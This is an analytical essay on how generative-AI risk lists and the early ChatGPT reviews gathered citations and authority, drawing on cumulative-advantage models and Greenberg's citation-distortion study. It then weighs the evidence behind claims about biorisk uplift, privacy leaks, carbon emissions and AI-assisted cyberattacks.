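Discrimination and misuse appeared in more than half of the lists both before 2023 and in every later period. On this evidence, they were canonical before anyone had reviewed the ethics of ChatGPT. Privacy appeared in exactly half of the early lists, just short of the threshold, and reached 68% only in 2024 and 2025.

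That rise looks like what one would expect if the 2023 reviews had promoted privacy, but the numbers are too small to support much. Each of the 16 lists accounts for about six percentage points. If they were a random sample, finding privacy in 8 of them would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. Two of the 16 are also the 2021 and 2022 versions of the DeepMind list, and counting them as one reduces privacy to 7 of 15.

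A simpler explanation is that the lists differ in length. Lists from before 2023 cover an average of 8.5 of the 24 categories, compared with 6.6 for lists from 2023 and 9.9 for later ones. Longer lists are more likely to include any given risk. Discrimination, privacy and misuse were all listed less often in 2023 and more often afterward, as the average length fell and then rose. Several of the 2023 lists were narrow by design, such as one on models with extreme capabilities that covers only two categories.

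False information, by contrast, went from 2 lists out of 16 to 15 out of 31, a much larger change than the growth in the lists' length would produce. The only two early lists that include it are the two from DeepMind. Most of the others dealt with AI in general, which includes programs that don't invent references, such as those that score loan applications. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that invented references, authors had an obvious reason to add the problem. The reviews of 2023 may have helped to spread the concern, but readers could also see the problem for themselves.

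The last row also makes alignment look less new. Hagendorff counts it among the new topics, but 11 of the 16 early lists include AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, more than include discrimination. Seven include attacks on AI systems, a category that covers jailbreaking. Papers on advanced AI had listed these risks for years, while ethics guidelines mostly had not. Some of the apparent change over time is therefore a difference between two groups of writers, whose work Hagendorff's later search brought together.

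The coding has flaws that matter with samples this small. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, placed it in only one category, and haven't tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. For Stahl and Eke, the table lists only environmental harm and the devaluation of human work, although their abstract names bias as a leading concern. The table also dates their paper to 2024 instead of 2023. For one list from 2021 and one from 2023, we can infer that discrimination is covered only from the row totals. A separate table of broad domains marks three more lists from 2023 as covering misuse, which would raise the count for misuse from 14 to 17 of 25.

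The selection rules also excluded most of the fast reviews. Slattery and colleagues left out editorials, commentaries and documents about a single sector, and the reviews by Sallam, Lo, and Dwivedi and colleagues each fit one of these categories. The paper by Nah and colleagues was included, although it is also an editorial. The counts can therefore show which risks were common before and after the reviews appeared, but little about the reviews themselves.

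## How early papers gather citations

The AI Risk Repository excludes most of the best-known reviews of 2023, but citation counts give some idea of how much notice other scholars took of them. By about April 2026, the papers by Sallam, Lo, and Dwivedi and colleagues each had more citations than any risk list in the Repository had a few months earlier. Early publication probably explains much of this, because papers that already have citations tend to attract more. It can't explain everything, since several risk lists came out years earlier and have far fewer citations.

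### The arithmetic of cumulative advantage

In 1965 Derek de Solla Price found that most papers receive few citations while a small number receive very many. In 1976 he proposed a mechanism called cumulative advantage, in which scholars are more likely to read and cite a paper that others have already cited, so a small early lead compounds. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how this makes a paper's citations depend on the order in which papers appear.

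Suppose that each new paper on a subject cites m earlier ones, and that the chance of its author picking a particular paper is proportional to k + a, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and a is a positive constant. Without the constant, a paper with no citations could never receive its first one. Existing citations matter less as the constant gets larger.

When n papers exist, they have made about mn citations in all. Adding up k + a over the n papers therefore gives mn + an, or (m + a)n. The next paper makes m citations, and a paper with k citations can expect this many of them:

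m(k + a) / [(m + a)n] = b(k + a) / n, where b = m / (m + a)

This means that when the literature grows by 1%, k + a grows by about b%. A quantity that behaves in this way is proportional to n raised to the power b, so k + a = Cn^b for some constant C. The i-th paper has no citations when it appears, at which point n equals i. Putting k = 0 and n = i into the equation gives C = a / i^b, and the expected number of citations is then:

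k = a[(n/i)^b − 1]

The derivation approximates the growth of the literature as smooth. Newman reached the same formula without this approximation.

To see the size of the effect, take the invented values m = 10 and a = 5, which make b two-thirds.

| Place in order of publication | Expected citations when 3,000 papers exist | Expected citations when 6,000 papers exist |
|---|---|---|
| 30th | 103 | 166 |
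| 300th | 18 | 32 |
| 1,500th | 3 | 8 |

The average paper in this example receives 10 citations, but only about the first 577 of the 3,000 papers can expect that many. Under the formula, the first 300 papers receive 65% of all citations, regardless of what any of the papers contain. As the literature doubles, the 30th paper gains another 63 citations and the 300th gains 14, so the later paper never catches up.

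The formula also measures time in papers rather than months, so a few weeks can matter a lot in a fast-growing subject. One database search, discussed below, found 1,873 documents mentioning ChatGPT by May 20, 2023, and 33,046 by the end of that year. The reviews by Dwivedi and colleagues, Sallam, and Lo were all online by April 18, which places them in roughly the first 6% of the year-end total.

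### How well the model fits real papers

Newman tested the formula on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, published between June 1998 and June 2008. Physicists had hardly studied the subject before 1998. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, the second tenth 26 and the last tenth 0.08. The newest papers had little time to collect citations, but the second tenth came out only a little later than the first. The formula fit the data best with a at 6.4 and b at about 0.78, so the invented values above are plausible.

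The usual explanation for the head start is that authors feel they have to cite something, and the first papers on a subject are, in Newman's phrase, "the only game in town". Some early papers in the sample still attracted few citations, and a small number of late ones received far more than the formula predicts.

*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model*, a 2016 paper, reports a more extreme case from the same subject. It compared the first article on "scale-free" networks, in which a few points have very many links, with 692 later articles that had the term in their titles. The first article had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the others would suggest. But this calculation requires a subject that clearly began with one paper, and many people began writing about ChatGPT at once.

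Newman also found no early advantage for papers on neural stem cells in adult animals, which gained citations at about the same rate whenever they appeared. Newman attributed this to the work being a branch of a larger, older literature on neural stem cells, so even its first papers had many others to compete with.

It is also unclear whether the 2023 reviews belong to an established field or a new one. If the ethics of ChatGPT is a branch of AI ethics, the reviews entered a literature that already had hundreds of papers and several long risk lists, and the citation model gives them no advantage. If research on ChatGPT is a field of its own, they were among its first papers. The reviews inherited risks from older lists, which suggests a branch, but citations could still follow the pattern of a new field, because a surgeon writing about ChatGPT may never have read a paper on AI ethics.

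Newman excluded review articles from the network sample because they tend to collect citations differently from other papers. The test therefore supports the model only for research articles, and applying the model to reviews is an assumption.

### Citations of risk lists and fast reviews

Slattery and colleagues used Google Scholar to look up the documents in their Repository on November 21, 2025. They calculated yearly citation rates using 2025 minus the publication year as each paper's age, which treats January and December papers from the same year alike. The last column of the table uses more exact dates where available and otherwise assumes publication on January 1, which gives a minimum rate.

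| Paper | Citations | Repository's yearly rate | Yearly rate with closer dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 version | 1,106 | 277 | About 280 |
| Nah and colleagues | 933 | 467 | At least 320 |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 version | 668 | 223 | At least 170 |
| Stahl and Eke | 352 | 352 | About 160 |

The DeepMind list has the most citations, but the editorial by Nah and colleagues gains them fastest on either calculation. Stahl and Eke's paper ranks second of these four only because the Repository dates it to 2024. Its rate is therefore calculated as if it had collected 352 citations in one year, although it had been online for more than two. With the correct date, it ranks fourth. The DeepMind list's citations are also split between two largely identical versions, which together have up to 1,774, depending on how many authors cited both.

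Being early did not help the oldest lists much. Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of ways AI could become dangerous has 138 citations, and a 2018 review of the safety of artificial general intelligence has 164. Of the 20 most cited documents in the Repository, eleven date from 2023 and six from earlier years. Cumulative advantage within the literature on AI risks would have favored the older papers. These numbers fit better with a surge of new readers in 2023, who mostly cited what had just come out.

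The reviews that the Repository excludes have more citations. A copy from about April 2026 of one online index of papers lists 3,375 citations for Dwivedi and colleagues, 2,582 for Sallam and 1,638 for *What Is the Impact of ChatGPT on Education?* These figures are comparable because they come from a single source, but other databases give lower ones. Lo's university lists 1,327 citations for the education review in Scopus, a large commercial index.

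Citation counts for the paper by Dwivedi and colleagues vary widely between databases. *The anatomy of a highly cited ChatGPT paper*, a blog post from February 2026, reports more than 3,000 citations in Scopus, which places the paper second among 28,562 documents on ChatGPT. Karahan, Ojemeni and Pan (2026), in *Mapping the machine*, give 2,306 in a Web of Science sample that runs to April 2026. The highest count for the paper, 3,375, is almost 50% above the lowest, so a difference of 20% or 30% between two papers means little if their counts come from different databases. But the database probably doesn't explain the gap between 3,375 and the 1,106 citations for the older DeepMind list, because Google Scholar usually finds more citations than other databases.

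The management paper has also gained citations faster as it has aged. It had 564 citations in June 2024, 15 months after publication, according to one study. If that figure and the 2,306 from Web of Science are comparable, the paper added about 1,740 in the next 22 months, more than doubling its monthly rate. Cumulative advantage would produce continued growth of this kind, but a simpler explanation is that a constant share of authors cite the paper while the number of authors rises.

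*Topics and Trends of Using ChatGPT in Education* (2026) examined 2,798 articles and conference papers. The number of publications tripled between 2023 and 2024 and grew moderately in 2025, but those from 2023 remain the most cited. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a better test would count only citations made in 2025. The study also found that the journal *Education Sciences* had the most citations per document. Lo's review, which has more than a thousand citations, appeared there and could account for much of that lead.

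### Maps of the ChatGPT literature

A citation network represents papers as points, with an arrow from each paper to every paper it cites. Lathabai, Prabhakaran and Raman (2024), in *ChatGPT Research: Insights from Early Studies*, drew two such networks, one for May 20, 2023, and one for the end of that year. (The similarly titled study of 3,231 articles is a different work.) They searched the Dimensions database for any mention of ChatGPT, not only in titles and abstracts.

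Of the 1,873 documents in the first network, 858 cited another document in the set or were cited by one, and the other 1,015 (54%) had no such link. In December, 11,627 of 33,046 were linked, so the isolated share had risen to 65%. Many of the isolated documents probably mentioned ChatGPT only in passing. Even so, a literature in which most papers have no citation links to the rest is not much like the self-contained field assumed in the model.

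Lathabai and colleagues then used a program to find clusters, groups of papers that often cite one another. In May there were eight large clusters, with 41 to 177 papers each, and seven tiny ones with two to four. By December, all 15 had grown or merged, leaving eight. Four large clusters and a tiny one, which had 511 papers in total in May, merged into a cluster of 1,759. The leading papers in the four large ones included a test of ChatGPT on the American medical licensing exam, a comparison of real and generated abstracts, and several pieces on whether a chatbot can be an author. The clusters merged because new papers cited work from more than one of them.

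For each large cluster, Lathabai and colleagues named the three papers that ranked highest on a measure comparing how much other papers draw on a paper with how much it draws on them. Several of these 24 papers are news stories or editorials, such as "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author". The reviews by Sallam, Lo, and Dwivedi and colleagues are not among the 24. They had been online for only a few weeks or months, and papers that cite many others in the network, as reviews often do, rank lower on this measure. Still, people writing about ChatGPT had other papers to cite before these reviews appeared.

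The early papers were prominent ten months later. In *Bibliometric Analysis on ChatGPT Research with CiteSpace*, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used CiteSpace, a program for mapping scientific literature, to analyze 2,465 articles. They collected the articles from Web of Science in March 2024, leaving out letters and editorials. The table shows the eight works these articles cited most.

| Work | Citations within the sample | Subject |
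|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues, 2023 | 315 | Test on the medical licensing exam |
| Sallam, 2023 | 231 | Review of healthcare uses and concerns |
| Gilson and colleagues, 2023 | 229 | Test on the medical licensing exam |
| Van Dis and colleagues, 2023 | 218 | Priorities for research on ChatGPT |
| Dwivedi and colleagues, 2023 | 180 | Opportunities, challenges and policy |
| Kasneci and colleagues, 2023 | 162 | Opportunities and challenges in education |
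| Rudolph and colleagues, 2023 | 149 | Assessment in higher education |
| Brown and colleagues, 2020 | 148 | Technical description of GPT-3 |

Seven of the eight papers appeared in 2023, and none is a risk list from before ChatGPT. The 2,465 articles commonly cite early papers from 2023, despite earlier work in AI ethics. This is the best evidence that the ChatGPT literature behaves at least partly like a new field, in which the earliest papers have an advantage in gathering citations.

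About one article in 11 cited Sallam and one in 14 cited Dwivedi and colleagues, so most cited neither review. The most cited paper in the table was a test with original data. Nan and colleagues also added up citations by author. Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist who covered ChatGPT for *Nature*, had 204 and Dwivedi had 203.

Nan and colleagues also grouped the articles by keyword. The three main themes were data processing, people's willingness to use ChatGPT, and lists of possible medical diagnoses, none of which is an ethical risk. Many authors who cited a review of concerns were evidently writing about something else and may have needed it only for a sentence on the drawbacks.

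Bernstein, Ramsamooj and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, sorted the 100 most cited papers on language models in Web of Science as of March 2024. Forty-three were in medicine and 26 in education. Twenty-three were narrative reviews, 16 were opinion pieces or editorials and four were systematic reviews, so at least 43 of the 100 mainly discussed other people's findings or gave the writers' own views.

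Ethical concerns came up in 21 of the 26 education papers, mostly cheating, false citations, unequal access and bias. Only three discussed privacy. Privacy would probably be less prominent on the standard list if highly cited education papers had determined what went on it.

### What co-citation can show

Many maps of research use co-citation, which occurs when one paper cites two others. Programs such as CiteSpace place two works close to each other if many papers cite both. The method is good at finding works that scholars associate with the same subject, without anyone having to read them.

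Co-citation is a poor guide to influence because it has no direction. Suppose 50 papers cite both the 2021 DeepMind list and the opinion paper by Dwivedi and colleagues. The contributors to the opinion paper may have taken ideas from the list, or they may never have seen it. The co-citation map would look the same either way, because the link depends only on what the 50 later papers cite. Two papers that came out on the same day can have a strong co-citation link although neither could have affected the other.

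The link between two works cited together also doesn't show why an author cited them. Ordinary citation counts don't show this either, but a citation from one paper to another at least shows that the later author knew of the earlier work or copied a reference to it.

### Quality, audience and authors

Newman tried to separate a paper's merits from its timing by comparing each paper with others on the same subject from about the same time, and picking out those with unusually many citations for their date. In *Prediction of highly cited papers*, Newman (2013) checked the 50 papers that had scored highest five years earlier, leaving out any that then had fewer than five citations. They had gained a median of 238 new citations, compared with 15.7 for control groups of 50 papers with the same combined number of earlier citations.

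That comparison exaggerates the difference. The control groups matched only in their totals, so a few famous papers could account for most of a group's earlier citations while the typical paper had few. The ratio of the new count to the old is a fairer measure, and it was 5.24 for the selected papers and 2.23 for the controls. If cumulative advantage were the only cause, the two ratios should be about equal, so something else about the selected papers attracted readers. Quality is an obvious candidate, but a well-known journal or a fashionable topic could have the same effect.

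The closest comparison among the reviews is between two papers in the same journal on nearly the same subject. Dwivedi and colleagues' paper has almost ten times as many citations as Stahl and Eke's, which used a more careful method for choosing and scoring the risks but came out six months later. The extra care evidently did not decide which paper people cited more.

Timing could account for most of the gap. The number of documents mentioning ChatGPT grew almost 18-fold between May 20 and December 31, 2023. With the invented values used earlier, a paper 18 times further along in the order of publication than another would get on average at most about a seventh as many citations. The exact positions of these two papers are unknown, so this shows only that a delay of a few months could matter a great deal.

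A broad audience is another likely cause. Dwivedi and colleagues collected 43 contributions on many industries and disciplines, so people in each of them have a reason to cite the paper. *The anatomy of a highly cited ChatGPT paper* reports citations from nearly every major field, including medicine, engineering, mathematics and the humanities. It also criticizes Dwivedi and colleagues' paper for listing many risks without ranking them or estimating their likelihood, and for presenting old debates about automation and plagiarism as new. These weaknesses may help such a list collect citations, since an author can cite it for almost any concern.

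The blog post goes further and argues that the paper's authority often took the place of evidence that did not yet exist. The citation totals do not establish this, because they do not show what authors cited the paper for.

Titles may also have mattered. A scholar who searches titles for "ChatGPT", as Lo did, will not find a risk list from 2021. Such searches would have favored the new reviews over older, more detailed lists, even among scholars who would have preferred the older lists if they had known of them.

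The prominence of authors is harder to assess. More than 70 people from over 20 countries signed the paper by Dwivedi and colleagues, and each could mention it to colleagues and cite it in later work. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described a related effect, in which the more famous of two scientists who make the same discovery tends to get the credit. *The Evolutions of the Rich get Richer and the Fit get Richer* (2017) treats this "Matthew effect" as another name for cumulative advantage. Newman distinguishes the two because the Matthew effect concerns a person's fame, while cumulative advantage concerns a paper's citations.

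A large team can't be necessary, however, because Sallam and Lo each wrote alone and still have thousands of citations between them. Like the management paper, their reviews came out early, cover a broad subject and have the word "ChatGPT" in the title. No one seems to have measured how much each of these contributed to the citation counts.

### Large fields and the effect of reviews

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects that publish more papers each year, the best-known papers receive a larger share of new citations, the list of the most cited papers changes less from year to year, and a new paper is less likely to ever join that list. Chu and Evans suggest that scholars who face too many new papers turn to the ones their field already knows.

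The literature on ChatGPT reached tens of thousands of documents within about a year, so it is large enough for the pattern Chu and Evans describe. The continued lead of education papers from 2023 fits that pattern. But Chu and Evans studied established subjects over long periods, while research on ChatGPT is young and spread over many disciplines, and its citation ranking has had little time to change. If papers published in 2030 still cite the 2023 reviews most, the comparison will be much stronger.

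The ranking of papers can also stay the same while the ranking of risks changes. Authors can keep citing Sallam out of habit while adding concerns that Sallam never mentioned. Slattery and colleagues did something similar when they extended the 2022 DeepMind list.

In *Creative Destruction* (2021), McMahan and McFarland analyzed millions of journal articles and found that once a review article covers them, most papers receive far fewer citations than otherwise expected, because authors cite the review instead. A few papers that connect different parts of the subject keep or gain attention, and together with the review they come to stand for the whole topic.

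The early reviews of ChatGPT may have drawn citations away from the letters and small experiments they summarized, but nobody appears to have tested this. In March 2024, the exam study by Kung and colleagues still had more citations than Sallam's review, so reviews did not displace every primary study. McMahan and McFarland looked at formal reviews, which usually cover research that has had years to develop, whereas Sallam and Lo covered papers that were a few weeks or months old and had few citations to lose.

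If the effect does hold for these reviews, an author who writes that ChatGPT invents sources may cite Sallam instead of the experiment that showed this. A reader who looks up the reference then finds another summary and has to trace the claim back at least one more step to learn how researchers tested it.

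## How repetition gives a risk claim weight

A claim that appears in fifty papers looks better supported than one in a single paper, even if only one of the fifty tested it and the others cited somebody else. To check, a reader has to follow the references back until they lead to data or stop. A neurologist did this in 2009 for a whole medical literature, and Hagendorff later argued that similar chains of citation had inflated claims about several risks of generative AI. The evidence for at least one of those risks has since become much stronger, so a warning repeated without checking can still turn out to be right.

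### Greenberg's study of one medical belief

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief was that beta amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibers and damages them. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and the belief influenced both research and treatment trials.

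Greenberg searched PubMed and found 242 papers that discussed the relevant molecules. He copied every statement about the belief from each paper, along with the references that supported it. He then separated papers with experimental data on the question from reviews, animal and cell experiments, and other papers, and marked each of the 675 citations as supportive, neutral or critical. A colleague checked the copying for 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data. Because the resulting citation network covered a single claim, it also showed the purpose of each citation.

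Greenberg then compared ten papers that had data. Four supported the belief, but all four came from one laboratory, two probably reported mostly the same data, and none counted how many muscle fibers were affected. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands in a typical sample.

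Later authors mostly ignored the contrary results. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this group, or about 50 each, while the six critical papers averaged about two. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The bias seems to have been against the findings rather than the researchers, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

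A second process, which Greenberg calls amplification, spreads a belief through papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive citation paths, or chains of references leading from paper to paper, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths can grow faster than citations because each new citation of a review adds a path to every paper the review cites. Suppose that a review cites four experiments and 50 later papers cite the review. Those 54 citations create 200 two-step paths from a later paper to an experiment, without any new experiments. In Greenberg's network, 95% of all paths ran through four reviews by a single research group, and the critical view had 28 paths in total.

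Some authors also changed what the cited papers had reported. The table gives four of the forms that Greenberg named.

| Name | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but alters its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it found no protein in three of five patients and very little in the other two |
| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | One paper proposed that deposits "may represent early changes", and a later one cited it for the statement that they come first |
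| Dead-end citation | Cites a paper that doesn't address the claim | Nine of the 37 citations about the timing of the deposits |
| Back-door invention | Presents short abstracts as full, peer-reviewed papers | Seven papers made 17 such citations to 12 abstracts |

Small errors like these can spread widely. Over the next ten years, the three diverted citations in the first row led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals that mentioned the belief and found citation bias or invention in eight of them. In some, the applicants used the distorted citations to argue for funding.

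None of this requires dishonesty. Scientists who find nothing have little reason to write about it again, so they repeat a negative result less often. No review mentioned the critical data, and many people who repeated the belief may never have heard of them. Greenberg suggests that the field was in an information cascade, in which people accept the prevailing view over what they know privately because agreement has advantages, which in science include publication and funding.

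Greenberg tested the effect of the bias by simulating a network in which every author who made the supportive claim also acknowledged the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the network's authorities. But Greenberg says he did no experiments on whether the belief was true. The study explains why people believed the claim, and people could believe a true claim for equally poor reasons.

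Greenberg also studied only one belief, chosen for its importance to patients, so we can't tell from it how common these distortions are, but there are signs of them elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applies Greenberg's method to operations that remove bowel cancer after it has spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, an article that questioned the benefit of the surgery received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* is closer to the debate about AI because it concerns a possible hazard, the chemical bisphenol A. Papers that concluded it was harmful were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than papers that did not, a far milder bias than the one Greenberg found.

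### The claims that Hagendorff questioned

In the discussion at the end of the scoping review, Hagendorff argues that much of the literature on generative AI repeats earlier publications without adding evidence, which makes some risks look larger. Hagendorff gives three claims as examples, then names other subjects with little evidence behind them, including cyberattacks. The table shows how many papers the discussion cites as making each claim, and what it offers against that claim.

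| Claim about generative AI | Papers cited as making it | Evidence offered against it |
|---|---|---|
| It can help people create pathogens | 5 | One experiment from 2024 and a blogger's trace of the citations |
| It leaks personal information | 5 | One paper from 2022 |
| Its carbon emissions are a serious problem | 4 | One paper from 2023 |
| Criminals use it for cyberattacks | 3 | None |

These papers are examples, so the counts don't measure how common each claim was. Still, none is by Sallam, Lo, or Dwivedi and colleagues. Three of the four papers on carbon, including the 2022 version of the DeepMind list, are older than ChatGPT. If citation chains inflated these risks, the best-known reviews of 2023 probably weren't the main links.

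Hagendorff's evidence for the chains is also much thinner than Greenberg's. The review contains no citation network for any claim, and only the pathogen claim comes with a citation trace, which someone else carried out. For leaks and carbon, Hagendorff cites a single paper against each claim. Five papers may make the same point because their authors copied it from one another or because they all read the same sound experiment. Nobody appears to have built a claim-by-claim network like Greenberg's for any risk of language models.

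When a chain of citations ends without data, the authors along it have passed on a claim they had not checked, but the claim may still be true. Calling a risk inflated also requires an independent estimate of its true size, and for most of these risks no good estimate existed in early 2024. It would also be a mistake to assume that a often-repeated claim is untested, because authors repeat well-tested claims too. Hundreds of papers mention that ChatGPT invented references, and a reader who traced that claim back would soon reach people who had looked the references up.

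### Help with creating pathogens

Hagendorff relied on *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, which traces the citations about biological risk in one policy paper. That paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. According to 1a3orn, good evidence would have to show both that a model provides information people can't easily find elsewhere and that the lack of such information stops them from making a weapon.

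The citations did badly by this standard. Some led to background papers on other subjects, and others to statements by the AI company Anthropic. After more than 150 hours of work with experts, Anthropic had concluded that the effect was probably small but growing fast. It did not publish the data. One academic paper contained no experiment and left open whether chatbots taught dangerous subjects any better than search engines. The remaining evidence was an experiment without a control group, so it could not show what the participants would have managed with the internet alone.

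The essay is openly hostile to its target, and a single policy paper can't represent a whole field. It also pays too little attention to the difference between current and future models, as its author later accepted. The policy paper had said that it was not calling existing models too risky. Researchers who ran another experiment without a control group similarly agreed that their results did not show a significant increase in risk from current models, but they stood by their warning about later ones.

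Hagendorff's counter-evidence was a 2024 experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues, one of a group of studies that mostly tested how well people could plan procedures and find information, not what they could do in a laboratory. Such a study is much better evidence that nobody had yet demonstrated the danger than that the danger was small. By the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had also concluded that the popular concerns lacked scientific support, but it limited this conclusion to the studies and models then available.

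The evidence changed over the next two years. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The tests didn't show that the models could provide such help, but the companies had at least run them and acted on the results.

Two studies from February 2026 included the comparison group that 1a3orn had asked for. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices weren't using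 them to their full potential.

The other study took place in a laboratory and had a quite different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models had completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without, although people with models tended to get further through the individual steps. A later analysis of the pooled data suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may have been no benefit.

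Hong and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the models. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while people with access became less convinced that it had.

Later authors could misuse the trial in the same way as the papers in Greenberg's network. So few people finished the main tasks that the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to a doubling, and citing it as proof that language models don't help would change its meaning. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle in the trial, and a repeat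 with newer models might give a different result.

By late 2026, there was good evidence that models help novices answer biology questions, and weaker evidence that they help modestly with practical work. Neither finding directly measures the chance of an attack. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the field, focusing mainly on the gap between such tests and real-world risk.

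Authors still rely on each other's warnings. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus among experts to support its statement that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. Experiments that bear on the question now exist, but unless the consensus document reports new data, Greenberg would count the citation as amplification.

### Personal data and carbon emissions

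The claim about personal data had firmer support from the beginning. It can be traced through the 2021 DeepMind list, for instance, to a real leak by the chatbot Lee Luda.

Hagendorff objects that language models are poor at connecting personal information with particular people, and that a true violation of privacy requires this connection. Hagendorff cites a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues in support. Earlier in the review, Hagendorff also cites that paper as one source of the concern about leaks, so it presumably offers some support to both sides.

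The objection is weak for other reasons too. A model that usually fails to match a telephone number with its owner may still sometimes print the two together, because they appeared together in the training text. The argument also depends on a narrow definition of a violation. Many people would object if a chatbot gave out their bank account number, even without their name. And a paper from 2022 can't show how well the models of 2026 connect facts with people.

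Hagendorff agrees with the papers under criticism that training and running the models causes significant carbon emissions, and cites a 2019 study for it. They disagree about what to compare the emissions with. According to a 2023 paper by Tomlinson and colleagues, an AI system emits less than a person who does the same task.

That comparison doesn't measure how much generative AI adds to total emissions, which is what most people are asking about. If a program produces a page of text with a tenth of the emissions of a human writer, but people then generate 20 times as many pages, the total doubles. The comparison also depends on what counts as the writer's emissions. If the figure includes food, heating and travel, most of those emissions continue after a program takes over the writing. Tomlinson's result is a good reason not to judge a single chatbot answer harshly, but it is weak evidence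 that concern about the total is exaggerated.

Nor is it obvious that repetition had made carbon unusually prominent, since sustainability came only fifteenth among Hagendorff's 19 topics.

The quantities in the comparison have changed since 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe a newer technique in which models use extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. They also report that at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, and that developers had announced investments of hundreds of billions of dollars in data centers. More computation per answer and more users would both raise emissions, while more efficient chips and cleaner electricity would lower them. The 2023 figure reflects none of this, so it is a poor guide to emissions in 2026.

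The *International AI Safety Report* covered privacy and environmental harm in its 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise from the most advanced systems. That change implies nothing about whether privacy leaks or emissions had become less serious.

### Cyberattacks

For cyberattacks, Hagendorff offered no contrary study and said only that the evidence was sparse or missing. The papers in the review raised concerns about fake identities, cloned voices, scam messages and malicious code. Some of these harms have since occurred on a large scale.

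By early 2026, AI companies had found criminals and groups linked to governments using AI tools in real attacks, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies can see how people use their products, but outsiders can't easily check what they report. Anthropic's 2023 statements about biology had the same problem. In November, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rated the evidence for AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud as strong because many incidents had been recorded and the number was growing rapidly. The number of recorded incidents can also grow because people report more of them.

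Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a warning and the evidence for it almost together that month, in two statements. On November 3 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents, as Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The warning was based on how quickly AI was finding flaws in software. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

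Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents. If the rise began in September, it was already under way when Horne spoke. Either the agency had not yet recognized it, or the two statements were about different things, since an attacker can use AI without exploiting a newly discovered flaw.

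According to the second statement, AI tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses under attack was new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. This supports the claim that AI helps attackers, but not the stronger claim that it lets them do things nobody could do before. Citing the NCSC for the stronger claim would repeat the kind of error that Greenberg found.

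Greenberg studied a belief about whether a protein damages muscle fibers in a particular disease. The answer does not depend on the year, so data from 1995 could still refute a paper from 2007. A claim about what language models can do, however, may be false of one model and true of its successor. Hagendorff could be right that the papers of 2023 had little evidence about cyberattacks, even if those papers were right about what was coming. But the attacks of 2026 don't make the earlier papers better evidence. Anyone supporting the claim today should cite those attacks, because most people writing in 2023 were making a prediction.

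## What happens when reviews are built from other reviews

Medicine soon had so many reviews of ChatGPT that researchers began to review the reviews. One group of concerns comes up in 41 of 42 reviews, but readers can't tell from that count how many separate studies are behind it. One team tried to measure the repetition among reviews of language models in healthcare and failed because the reviews listed their sources too poorly. Other scholars have openly reused whole reviews and risk lists as source material. In the best-documented case, the list used as a template was finished before ChatGPT existed.

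### Study overlap

Study overlap is the degree to which several reviews count the same primary studies. *Repurposing landscape of N-acetylcysteine*, a review of reviews about a drug, gives the example of three reviews that all include the same ten studies, which may lead a reader to believe that 30 results agree when there are only ten.

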